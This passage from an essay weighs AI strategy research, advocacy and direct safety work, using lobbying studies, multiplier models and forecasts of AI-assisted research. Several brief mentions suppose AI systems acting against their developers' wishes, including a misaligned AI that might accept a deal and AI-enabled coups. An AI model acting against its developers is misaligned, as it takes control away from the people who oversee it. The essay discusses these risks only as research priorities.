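We know about the chip controls and the company safety frameworks because they were adopted. When a group spends two years urging a company to adopt a rule and the company ignores it, the group has little reason to write about the attempt. Suppose five AI strategy projects have clearly changed a major decision. The success rate would be one in two if researchers made ten attempts and one in a hundred if they made 500, and we can't tell which from the five successes alone.

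Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, point out that much research on lobbying relies on captivating examples that aren't typical. To avoid this, they picked organisations at random from official lobbying reports, giving the busiest a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had most recently worked on, however dull or hopeless it was. Nobody has sampled AI strategy research this way, so the evidence on how often it succeeds has to come from other fields.

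### When officials hear about research

Brazilian mayors can change many local policies on their own, so studying them is a good way to test whether research changes a decision once it reaches the right person. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) ran an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that more people pay their taxes when the town sends reminder letters. Surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later and reached an official in 81% of them.

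About 38% of the invited mayors attended the talk. In the control group, 32% of towns used reminders, and attending raised that share by about 10 percentage points. So the talk changed policy in roughly one in ten towns whose mayor heard it, or one in 26 whose mayor was invited. The true effect of attending could be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points.

This is an impressive result for 45 minutes, but the conditions were unusually good. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend hardly anyone, and the invitation came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that recommending the letters without any evidence would have worked just as well. In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, about a quarter of officials didn't change their estimates after seeing a study's result.

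A funder or a head of research at an AI company can sometimes decide alone, as a mayor can, so a 10% success rate is a reasonable hope for a cheap, harmless suggestion made in person. But AI strategy researchers usually ask for something more expensive and support it with arguments rather than randomised trials.

Even organisations that help to produce the evidence often don't use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up all 73 trials that 30 American cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply behavioural science. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as a request to pay overdue fines. The cities adopted the message in 27% of cases.

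The trial results had little effect on which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 25% of the messages that seemed to have backfired and 30% of those that clearly worked. If that gap is real, good evidence raised the chance of adoption by only about five percentage points. Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more. Cities that did adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases, while those trying a new kind of message kept it in only 6 of 52 cases and sent nothing in the rest. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful things.

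AI companies reorganise much faster than city governments, so inertia may matter less there. Still, a researcher probably has a better chance of persuading a company to add a question to a safety test it already runs than to set up a new team, though the extra question is also likely to be worth less.

### How much research do policymakers cite?

Policy documents cite a small share of academic publications. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched a database of documents from governments, think tanks, charities and international bodies for citations of 18.3 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019. By June 2020, these documents had cited 3.9% of the publications at least once. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. An interview published by COSSA (2024), an American association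 of social science organisations, reports that policy documents had cited 4% of a sample of about a million articles, while other scholars had cited 58%.

The share depends heavily on which documents count. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) describes two earlier studies that used a different database and found shares of 0.32% and 1.12%.

These figures are a poor guide to p, the chance that a piece of research changes a decision. Most of the publications were never meant to influence policy, so a paper written for policymakers should be cited more often. But a citation doesn't always mean the paper influenced a decision, and officials can act on a paper without citing it. Fang and colleagues could also only match publications that had a standard digital identifier, which many AI strategy reports lack.

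The delay is more worrying for AI. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. A strategy researcher can't wait ten years for officials to find a paper, which is another reason to talk to officials directly.

Citations also go disproportionately to a small group of scientists, according to *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025), which analysed 230,737 papers cited by international organisations. Having been cited in policy documents before was a crucial predictor of being cited again. Newcomers therefore probably have a lower than average chance of being cited, and established advisers a higher one.

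### How often does lobbying change the law?

Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. The issues ranged from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers who treat patients in nursing homes. After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of them. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27.

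Significant changes occurred on 28% of issues, but that figure isn't the success rate of a lobbying campaign, because some of the changes would have happened without any lobbying. Also, on 22 issues, groups that wanted different changes worked against one another, so they couldn't all succeed.

The president's position mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. In their statistical model, a side that wanted change had a 24% chance of getting at least some of it within two years if the administration wasn't defending the existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was.

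The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on only 52% of issues, partly because rich groups tend to attract rich opponents. A large advantage in resources may still help. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the side seeking change had far greater resources than its opponents, and on one of the seven where the side defending existing policy did.

It is unclear whether AI laws are easier or harder to pass than these. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that existing policies usually reflect earlier rounds of lobbying, so the groups that benefit are already in place to defend them. AI has fewer such policies, which may help explain how California and New York passed laws so quickly. But the companies that new rules would bind are rich and already organised. Lobbying is also slow. On 62 of the 98 issues, advocates were active both before and after the two years the researchers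 first studied. For someone who expects the important decisions about AI soon, the two-year figures are more relevant than the four-year ones.

### Experiments on lobbying

Lobbyists, like campaign groups, can pick likely winners. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators the lobbyist contacts. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four such experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures and found no sign that the lobbyists gained any support.

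In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed them on bills to help veterans. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to discuss with them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. In the other three, professional lobbyists for colleges sent research to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any legislators in either group tweeted it. Tweets are a weak measure of influence, and the lobbyists might have had more effect before the bills were written.

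The first experiment also had a member of the legislature's own staff give the same briefings. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral insider more than an advocate, which would fit the idea that Saif Khan and Jason Matheny had more influence inside the government than their papers had from outside, but the staffer's effect was small. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills assigned to the staffer, but some of those bills happened to be popular already. After correcting for this, the gain was only 4 points, which could easily be chance. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found a gain of about 5 points, so the effect may well be real.

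Voters may be more persuasive than lobbyists. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports an experiment in which legislators who got at least one call from a constituent were 11–12% more likely to support a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post, describes this trial and an earlier one that found a gain of 20 percentage points. But one more supporter rarely decides a vote. The post uses a model to estimate that changing the outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in the US Congress. At ten minutes per message, that is about 1.7 person-years for Michigan and 220 for Congress.

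Blocking a bill seems to be easier than passing one. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, a study of three state legislatures, found that lobbying predicted what happened to a bill especially well when the lobbyists opposed it. Lobbying didn't win votes in committees, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. The link between opposition and failure may exist partly because lobbyists choose to oppose bills that are already in trouble. Even so, the study is bad news for supporters of AI regulation, because the industry can stop a bill by keeping it off the agenda, without having to win a public vote.

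### Putting the rates into the formula

To use these rates in the formula for the net multiplier, we need p multiplied by s, the chance of changing a decision that would not have changed anyway. For the mayors, the comparison with the control group already gives this chance, which is 10% for those who heard the talk and 4% for those who were invited.

Estimating one group's effect on a law takes some guessing, because the 24% and 6% are the chances that a whole side gets some change. I assume that half of those changes would have happened without lobbying, and that ten equally important groups campaigning for the law each add a tenth of the remaining chance. One group then adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of change when the president doesn't oppose it and 0.3 when he does.

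The table below assumes that each success improves people's work by 50% for two years, as in the original worked example. The costs are guesses.

| | Small target: 10 people | Medium target: 200 people | Very large target: 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in person-years | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Chance needed to match direct work | 10% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Net multiplier with a 10% chance | 1.0 | 4.0 | 25 |
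| With a 4% chance | 0.4 | 1.6 | 10 |
| With a 1.2% chance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| With a 0.3% chance | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The 25 in the last column assumes a 10% chance of changing a decision that large, but none of these studies found that a single group had such a chance. It is more realistic to assume that the chance of success falls as the target gets larger. A 10% chance of redirecting ten people only matches direct work, a 4% chance of redirecting 200 is somewhat better, and a law that affects 5,000 people gives a multiplier of between 0.8 and 3.

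The last column is the least certain. The 0.8 would become 1.9 if the law lasted five years rather than two, and the 3.0 would become 0.6 if the group needed 100 person-years rather than 20. But the table suggests that a researcher should rarely spend a year trying to persuade a team of ten, unless the team has asked for advice or needs to make only a small change to something it already does.

### Why a few successes matter so much

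Suppose a funder pays for 100 strategy projects that cost one person-year each. Eighty achieve nothing, 15 achieve as much as one person-year of direct work, four achieve as much as ten, and one achieves as much as 300. The average is 3.6, so the funder did much better than if it had paid for direct work. Without the best project, the average would be 0.6.

A funder who backed only projects that were likely to succeed would probably miss most of the value of research and advocacy. Decisions vary enormously in how many people they affect, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that when policy changed, the change was significant twice as often as it was modest.

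However, this makes the average very hard to estimate. If each project has a 1% chance of being the big success, there is a 37% chance that 100 projects won't include one, and someone who evaluated them would wrongly conclude that strategy research is worse than direct work. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the true chance is one in 500, the average project is worth only about 1.2 person-years, but there is an 18% chance that the 100 projects will include at least one big success and look three times as good as they are.

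More data is of limited help in estimating how often extreme successes occur. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* examined cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes, whose effects are much easier to measure than influence. The estimates fit both a power law, in which extreme successes are rare but can be enormous, and a log-normal distribution, in which they are rarer still. There were too few extreme cases to tell which distribution was right, but the value of a bet on an extreme success depends on the answer.

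A funder with 100 projects can accept 99 failures for one success, but a researcher who makes ten attempts in a career, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 90% chance of never succeeding. The researcher will also find it very hard to learn from experience, because ten failures are likely whether the work is good or bad.

### Can a multiplier be in the thousands?

Some people argue that the best uses of time or money are thousands or millions of times better than ordinary ones. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers*, imagines Ana, a software engineer who spends a tenth of her salary on socks for her colleagues. She would do 40 times as much good by giving the socks to a homeless person, and giving them to the poorest people in the world would multiply that by ten. Kwa adds six more improvements, such as choosing a better cause, earning more and taking more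 risk. Together, the improvements multiply the good she does by about 20 million.

Because the advantages multiply, Ana loses 90% of what she could have achieved if she misses a single tenfold improvement, however well she does everything else. Kwa concludes that information is extremely valuable when it determines whether someone can get one of these advantages. This is also an argument for strategy research, which is supposed to supply such information.

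Brian Tomasik had already argued against differences of this size in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014). He thinks many charities differ by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and charities in the same field probably by less than about five. His main reason is that everything has side effects, and a charity that is far better at its main job is unlikely to be equally far ahead in all of them. In his example, one charity scores 1,000 on its main goal and has side effects worth 10, 40 and −20, for a total of 1,030. Another scores 1 and has side effects worth 0.5, 6.5 and −1, for a total of 7. The first charity is therefore 147 times as good overall, rather than 1,000 times.

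Tomasik gives two other reasons that apply directly to AI. The first is that somebody else will probably fund an extraordinarily good opportunity eventually. In 2014 he guessed that about $1 million a year went to the problem of controlling advanced AI, which made each dollar look immensely valuable. He expected much more money to follow, which would make early work a tiny part of the total. It did, but he also noted that early work may have been valuable mainly because it attracted the later money. The second reason is that an apparent bargain may be a mistake, because if nobody has proposed an idea before, there may be a good reason that its inventor has missed.

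This is consistent with the example of the 100 projects, because Tomasik is talking about what you can expect in advance. He accepts that actual results can differ by much more. One lottery ticket can turn out to be worth a million times as much as another, but you can't tell which one when you buy it.

When a commenter raised Tomasik's objection, Kwa mostly agreed. Kwa wrote that the side effects of giving socks to colleagues completely outweigh the direct benefit of the socks, and are probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of starting a charity. That would reduce the factor of 20 million to 1,000 at most.

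Side effects don't always reduce the differences between charities, though. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, points out that they may multiply the direct effects instead of adding to them. If each life saved has the same side effects on average, a charity that saves 1,000 times as many lives as another also has 1,000 times the side effects, so the ratio between the two doesn't change.

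Strategy research has both kinds. The factors in the formula multiply, but an author may learn something even from writing a report that everyone ignores. If that learning adds 0.1 person-years to every project, then two projects with expected gains of 3 and 0.003 person-years are worth 3.1 and 0.103 in total, which differ by a factor of about 30 rather than 1,000.

A bigger problem with multiplying the advantages is that you often can't have them all at once. In the table above, the very large target has 500 times as many people as the small one, but it costs more to influence, and the chance of success is 0.3% instead of 10%. As a result, its net multiplier is slightly lower, at 0.8 compared with 1.0.

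Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had a similar argument with a critic about whether advocacy is worth ten or a hundred times as much as direct work. The critic thought Todd relied too much on data about direct programmes, which understate how much the options differ. In practice, a donor can combine several advantages, for example by funding advocacy for the best policy on a neglected problem. But the critic agreed that advocacy by itself doesn't multiply the expected good by 100.

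That concession greatly lowers the net multiplier. An engineer can also choose a neglected problem and the best approach to it, so those advantages don't favour advocacy over direct work. If choosing the right problem multiplies impact by ten and advocacy multiplies it by another ten, an advocate on the right problem does 100 times as much good as an engineer on the wrong one, but only ten times as much as an engineer who chose equally well. For most targets, the success rates in this section don't support even a factor of ten.

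## When is direct work the better use of a person's year?

If a field already has plenty of people giving advice and few to act on it, one more adviser adds little. Jason Green-Lowe argued in a 2025 series of essays, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that American AI governance had reached this point. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington.

He was comparing two kinds of influence, research and advocacy, and left technical safety work out of his count. But the same reasoning applies to the choice between influence and direct work, because advice about safety research is useless without researchers to follow it.

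### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe used the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out government staff, most professors and British groups such as GovAI, which had 32 research positions.

The count relies on snap judgments about people's biographies, and Green-Lowe didn't publish the list of names. He also had a stake in the result, because most of the large AI safety funders had turned his group down. He excluded its ten staff because he expected them to need other jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1 researchers per advocate. Some researchers also brief officials, so he tested the ratio by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it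 as a professional. That still leaves nearly three researchers per advocate. The ratio was therefore probably about right for 2025, though it may have fallen since, because pro-safety groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

Green-Lowe explained the problem with this ratio by comparing it to building houses. A crew of 1,000 with 300 acres to fill should have a full-time surveyor, because a good layout helps all the other workers. A crew of two should not, because it will be lucky to finish a couple of houses, however neatly they are arranged. If there are five surveyors and one carpenter, one of the surveyors should retrain as a carpenter, even if that surveyor is brilliant and retraining takes six months. Surveying is useful in all three cases, but how useful depends on the number of carpenters.

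Research also loses value with each step between it and the result. In Green-Lowe's scheme, officials who pass or enforce laws are at step 0, advocates who persuade them are at step 1, and people who draft laws for the advocates are at step 2. Commentary on a particular proposal is at step 3, and general theory is at step 4. A general overview of AI risks affects the law only if somebody uses it to improve a proposal, somebody else turns the proposal into a bill, an advocate takes the bill to Congress, and Congress passes it. If each of these has a 50% chance, the overview has a 6% chance of contributing to a law, compared with 25% for a draft bill. An overview could make up for its lower odds if there were ten drafters for it to help.

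Green-Lowe thought that most governance research was at steps 3 and 4, and that researchers had already produced many good policies that nobody was promoting. Meanwhile, congressional offices lacked much more basic information, which could be provided without new research. In December 2024 at least five of them were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later the director of a district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is.

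### A model of the right ratio

Suppose D people work on the central task, S people support them, and their output is D × S^a. The exponent a measures how much the support helps. With 1% more supporters, each person on the central task produces about a% more.

Moving one person from support to the central task increases output by a fraction 1/D and reduces it by a fraction a/S. The two fractions are equal at the best split, so S/D = a.

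A ratio of 3.6 is therefore right only if adding 1% more researchers makes each advocate about 3.6% more effective. Doubling the number of researchers would then make each advocate about 12 times as effective, which is very hard to believe. The table shows what lower values of a would mean for the 258 people Green-Lowe counted.

| a | Best number of researchers per advocate | Output at that ratio, compared with the actual one | Value of one more researcher, in advocates |
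|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 times | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 times | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 times | 0.28 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | the same | 1 |

The last column, a × D / S, is the net multiplier of support compared with the central task. You can use the same formula to compare strategy research with direct work. According to 80,000 Hours, only dozens of people do AI strategy research, while over a thousand work on AI safety. If 50 strategy researchers advise 1,000 people and a is only 0.1, the net multiplier is 2. It would fall to 1 if there were 100 strategy researchers, or if a were 0.05. So by Green-Lowe's reasoning, AI safety as a whole may have too few strategy researchers, even if American governance has too many.

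The model also undervalues governance researchers, because it counts only the advocates they help. Researchers also write for funders, companies and officials, and any number of people can use the same finding at once. If a is 0.5, 202.5 is the right number of researchers for 405 users, so the ratio would be fine if another 350 people benefited as much as the advocates do. At least that many people could benefit, but Green-Lowe would say that most of them never read the papers.

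Being able to reuse findings also weakens the case for hiring more researchers. Advocates can draw on everything already published, so another year of research may add only a little. But somebody has to explain the basics again whenever an official changes jobs.

A more serious problem is that output in the model can never be negative. If advocates are campaigning for a harmful law, adding more of them does more harm. Suppose 50 advocates support a policy that has a 70% chance of doing one unit of good per advocate and a 30% chance of doing one unit of harm. Their expected output is 20 units. If they could learn from research in advance whether the policy was harmful, they would drop it if it was, and expected output would rise to 35. Without the research, it would take about 38 more advocates to produce the same gain.

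How much to spend on such research depends on how likely you think it is that a reasonable-looking policy will do harm. Green-Lowe thinks almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on the status quo, and anyone who agrees should prefer advocacy. Someone who fears that export controls have made a race with China more likely should want more research before advocacy.

The model also assumes that twice as many advocates achieve twice as much. That is doubtful, given how little support lobbyists have gained in experiments.

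### Is the research good enough?

Christiano took nearly the opposite view about charity in 2014. He and Grace discussed the claim that people should work on outreach because funders ignore research on which causes to support. Christiano thought that many more people might care about such research than did at the time, and that "a primary bottleneck is that the product is not good enough". He accepted that outreach might be a better bet, but he was less certain of it and guessed that a more convincing product would be more effective at reaching the most important people.

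GiveWell's early growth supports Christiano's view. GiveWell put most of its effort into research and little into marketing, and it still attracted many donors, including a large foundation. But those donors were already looking for good charities. Few members of Congress look for papers on AI governance, and the American cities that tested messages to residents were barely more likely to adopt the messages that worked than the ones that didn't. Better research probably persuades careful funders much more than it persuades legislatures. Christiano was talking about donors and Green-Lowe mainly about politicians, so they could both be right.

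Research and advocacy can also be hard to tell apart. In a discussion of Green-Lowe's essays, someone offered *AI 2027* as an example of research that had reached the vice president. Someone replied that its main text is advocacy, since it tells a story with a good ending and a bad one and leaves the research to separate pages for readers who want to check it. Another participant pointed out that ordinary lobbyists get stuck when a congressional aide asks why engineers can't just code in the goals they want, but that Kokotajlo and his co-authors could answer because they had spent years on research. The same person thought they should do less research and meet more officials now that the scenario was finished.

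Some people would rather work on the technical problem. They argue that if researchers find a cheap way to make AI safe, companies will use it, and nobody will have to out-lobby an industry that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a good argument for direct work if companies do adopt cheap safety measures. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical safety group Redwood Research, has become much less confident that they will. He has said that about 40 measures, none of which seem that hard, would probably remove most of the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. However, companies have little time or appetite for them.

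If Shlegeris is right, inventing another measure is worth little until someone persuades companies to adopt the existing 40. But those measures may not work on AI that is far more capable than people, and someone has to invent a solution before anyone can lobby companies to adopt it.

### Strategy research from a desk

In 2019 three researchers, writing for a new organisation that does strategy research, argued that people trying to prevent human extinction should prioritise strategy research over other research. They divided research into three levels. Values research is about what to aim for, strategy research is about how best to achieve it, and tactics research is about how to carry out the plan. People who skip strategy research end up acting on assumptions they have never examined, such as the assumption that when something seems important, you should try to persuade influential people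 of it.

The three researchers expected progress at each level to follow an S-curve, starting slowly because the questions are vague and tangled. Progress speeds up as each answer leads to several clearer questions, then slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. By then, research at the next level down is more valuable. They therefore recommended working at the highest level where new information makes the most difference. For preventing extinction, they thought that level was strategy, because people agreed on the goal but didn't know which actions would help and which would do harm.

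They also described when this advice would be wrong. If people already know enough to act but few are willing to, lobbying is better. And if dangerous AI may arrive soon, strategy research might not produce useful results in time, so people may do better to act on their best guess. In 2019 the three researchers were reluctant to assume that time was short, but that is much easier to believe now that experienced forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027.

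One reader agreed that much was uncertain but doubted that more research could change that. He or she was excited about work that would immediately help Open Philanthropy allocate its money, but pessimistic about outsiders trying to work out in the abstract how to divide resources between risks. The reader expected useful strategy work to look more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton discovering the laws of mechanics. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what insiders already know. Another commenter had heard that people at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI were discussing a fair amount of strategy in private documents.

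One of the three researchers answered that the best company strategies rely on a lot of research by employees and consultants. Companies can also check their plans against their profits, while people trying to prevent extinction have no such feedback, so their plans probably need more study. The sceptical reader still thought that researchers had already found nearly all the major considerations this kind of work could reliably uncover. The researchers could disprove this, the reader said, by producing something valuable within a few years.

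The reader was probably wrong that there was little left to find, since Forethought's research later gave Ethan Perez and 80,000 Hours reasons to change their priorities. But the reader seems to have been right about the advantage of working close to decision-makers, because METR, Cotra and Saif Khan all did so or became decision-makers themselves. An outsider can get some of the same advantage by asking a funder or an official, before starting the research, what they need to know.

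### Recruiting people to recruit people

Peter Hurford, a member of the effective altruism movement, warned that it could fall into a "meta trap", in which people help one another do good but too few do good directly. The warning was mainly about general promotion of the movement and, as *Thoughts on the meta trap* notes, did not cover research on which causes to support.

Hurford gave the example of a donor who pays someone to find volunteer mentors for new student groups. The groups recruit students, who eventually give money to good charities. Hurford had funded a version of this plan. Each step could multiply the effect of the donation, but if any step fails, the charities get nothing. The plan is even riskier if the groups teach students that the best thing they can do is set up more groups.

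Whether recruiting achieves more than direct work can depend heavily on how fast the group grows and how much time is left. Suppose that only the next five years of work on AI safety will matter. Someone who does direct work throughout contributes five person-years. If that person recruits instead, and every member of the group brings in one more each year, there will be 16 people after four years. They contribute 16 person-years if they all do direct work in the fifth year. But if the group grows by only 50% a year, it will have about five people by then and contribute no more than the one person doing direct work throughout. If time runs out a year early, the group will have done no direct work at either growth rate. It may also be unrealistic to expect good recruiters to become researchers so quickly.

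Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that everyone already agreed the movement shouldn't spend all its resources on helping itself, and that the useful question was how much it was spending. Todd estimated the share at less than 5%, using a broader definition that included research on causes. If everybody split their donations equally between direct charities and this kind of work, as Hurford was trying to do, spending on it would have to grow tenfold. Todd guessed that the best share was 10–20%.

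AI safety funding is now much closer to an equal split between recruiting and direct research. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that Coefficient Giving's team for training, recruiting and similar work gave away over $150 million in 2025, most of it probably related to AI, which is about as much as Coefficient gave for technical safety research. This comparison overstates recruiting's share, because AI companies also pay for a lot of safety research, and fellows at programmes like MATS do research while they train. But people can no longer defend recruiting on the grounds that it gets only 5% of the money.

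Bergal, who works on that team, thinks it should still attract more people. She argues that many of the next people to join groups such as Apollo, METR and GovAI could found or help lead a training or recruiting organisation, and would achieve more that way. She admits she has no rigorous method for comparing the two. Shlegeris's view is more useful evidence because he runs a research group. He told Bergal that Redwood and MATS represent two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that it is very unclear which is better. He thinks a rule of avoiding MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong.

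MATS differs from Club Club because most of its alumni go on to do research rather than run more fellowships. Hurford's warning matters most when recruits mainly become recruiters, and much less when they do the research themselves.

### Choosing how to spend a year

| | Favours strategy research | Favours advocacy | Favours direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Someone with authority wants the answer | You can meet the people who decide | Nobody in particular is waiting for advice |
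| Question | The answer is unknown and could change the plan | The answer is fairly clear, but the people who decide haven't heard it | People agree on what to do, but it isn't done |
| Timing | There is time to finish the research before the decision | The decision is a few months away | No important decision is coming up |
| People who could act | Many, with few advisers | Enough to carry out the policy | Few, with many advisers |
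| Your strengths | Judgement about vague questions | Gaining the trust of strangers | Technical or practical skill |

The first row is the easiest to check. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who believe they influence policy should ask themselves which officials they have spoken to that month, and what those officials will now do differently. If a paper took four weeks to write, he recommends spending at least eight hours getting it to someone with the authority to act on it. Those eight hours add 5% to the time spent, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success from 4% to more than 4.2%. A researcher who can't think of anyone to send the paper to should consider direct work instead.

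Even research on a good question can come too late to be useful. A year-long study can't inform a vote six months away, but an advocate can use what people already know. Direct work depends less on any one decision, though a safety tool also has to be ready before companies deploy the systems it is meant for.

The multiplier describes a typical person, and personal fit can easily outweigh it. Neel Nanda argues in *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* that a good research record is only weak evidence of good judgement about the big picture, because the two require different skills. An excellent safety researcher who moves into strategy may be only average at it. If a year of their direct work is worth three typical years of direct work, and a year of average strategy work is worth two, direct work is the better use of their year. But someone who is average at technical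 work and unusually good at winning officials' trust would give up much less by switching.

People can also divide their time. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks those who do direct work should spend more of their time helping to bring in others. But Green-Lowe warns that part-time advocates get too little practice to become good at persuading politicians. A researcher who mentors a newcomer for a few hours a week doesn't have that problem, because the newcomer mostly wants to learn the work the researcher does the rest of the time.

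## What changes when AI systems can do strategy research?

If AI systems will soon do a strategy researcher's year of work in a few days, most of the questions they could study now can wait. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Which questions can't we punt?* that researchers should plan on this basis. There are far more open questions than people to answer them, and AI will eventually add so much capacity that today's work will be a tiny part of the total. So a question deserves human attention now if someone must make a decision that depends on the answer before AI can help, or if the answer would make that help arrive sooner or work better.

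They say this early period ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. At that level, the field could do a year of its present work in under four days. In February 2026 they guessed this was about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. The short end is August 2027, which seems less extreme now that the *AI 2027* team expects AI to be able to replace a company's research staff that year.

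AI help shortens T in the formula for the net multiplier. Suppose a researcher answers a question two years before AI would have. If a government uses the answer within those two years, the researcher can take credit for a better decision. But if the government makes the decision in the third year, T is zero, however important the question was.

### Which questions can wait?

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think researchers should assume a question about the later stages of AI can wait unless they have a particular reason to study it now. The questions that can wait often have the highest stakes.

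| Area | Can probably wait | Worth studying now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living with superintelligent AI agents | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very powerful AI makes possible | Whether AI makes coups a serious danger before then |
| Deals with AI | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems that can make deals will arrive early |
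| AI welfare | How companies should respond to each kind of self-report from a model | Which early decisions will be hard to reverse |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Concepts that will help people think about it later |

They still recommend a quick first answer to a question that can wait, in case help from AI doesn't come. They also make an exception for work on basic concepts, because AI may be able to do research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones.

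Faster thinking doesn't speed up every kind of preparation. One commenter's example is systems for detecting and stopping new diseases, which take time to build however good the plan is. Coalitions also take time, because people have to get used to an idea and learn to trust one another.

Helping AI to do strategy research sooner could have a large multiplier. If 50 people do this work now and AI could do 100 times as much, it would do 5,000 person-years of research a year, or about 96 a week. Someone who spent a year bringing that capacity forward by one week would have a gross multiplier of about 96. The net multiplier would be much lower if the extra week came after the important decisions, or if AI produced reports that were convincing but wrong. People may also have to do some strategy research themselves to learn to recognise good AI work, just as it is easier to hire for a job you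 know how to do.

### Ord's calculation

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the argument is much weaker if the help is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does more than 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it does hardly any. Present work loses more than 99% of its value in the first case and almost none in the second, so its expected value falls to about half (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505). With a 90% chance of AI help, it falls to about a tenth.

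Halving the value of a project often won't change what someone should work on. If a researcher's best project on a late-stage topic is three times as valuable as their best project on an early-stage one, it is still 1.5 times as valuable after halving. If its value fell by 90% instead, it would have to start out about ten times as valuable to match the early-stage project.

Ord also worked out how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumed logarithmic returns, so the value of one more year of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the years already spent on it. Let V be the topic's importance, x the years of work on it, and r the chance that AI makes that work redundant. One more year is then worth about (1 − r) × V / x. If this value is higher for one topic than for another, the field can gain by moving someone to the first, so the best split makes it equal for all topics.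 The years spent on each topic should therefore be proportional to (1 − r) × V.

A topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should therefore get half as much work as an equally important topic with no such chance. If the chance is 90%, it should get a tenth as much. With 30 researchers to divide between the two topics, the best split puts 10 on the topic that might become redundant if the chance is 50%, and about 3 if it is 90%.

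Ord noted that the calculation assumes AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or almost none. Under logarithmic returns, if AI does m times as much work on a topic as people do, an extra year of human work keeps 1/(1 + m) of its value. That is a quarter in a middle case where AI does three times as much. If AI is equally likely to do no work, three times as much as people or 100 times as much, present work keeps 42% of its value on average.

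Ord thought that, on many topics, it was hard to be more than 90% confident that AI would help enough. Outsiders may not have access to the best tools, and AI may get good at engineering long before it gets good at philosophy. People may also need the answer earlier than expected, because others have to get used to an idea before they will act on it. Cotton-Barratt was less doubtful, because a period of explosive progress would make many things easy that are hard today. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would be much better at thinking about space before anyone went to the Moon.

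Cotton-Barratt's analogy works best for questions that somebody will want to pay to answer. An AI company will readily use AI to improve its chips, but it may not ask who should be able to overrule the company. Ord's caution seems right for questions like the second, even if AI could answer them easily.

### Which futures should researchers aim at?

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but doubted that a simple discount was the right approach. If a project matters only in futures where AI help doesn't come in time, the researcher should ask how much influence the project would have in those futures.

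A human report could be valuable enough in futures without AI help to more than offset the chance that AI help makes it redundant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the help doesn't come, and the report is useful only in that case. If decision-makers would then have no other good advice, the report might be worth three times the usual estimate, so its expected value would be 1.5 times that estimate. If those futures were so chaotic that the report had only a fifth of its usual value, its expected value would be a tenth of the estimate. Cotton-Barratt expected futures without AI help to go worse, but didn't know whether present work would have more influence in them.

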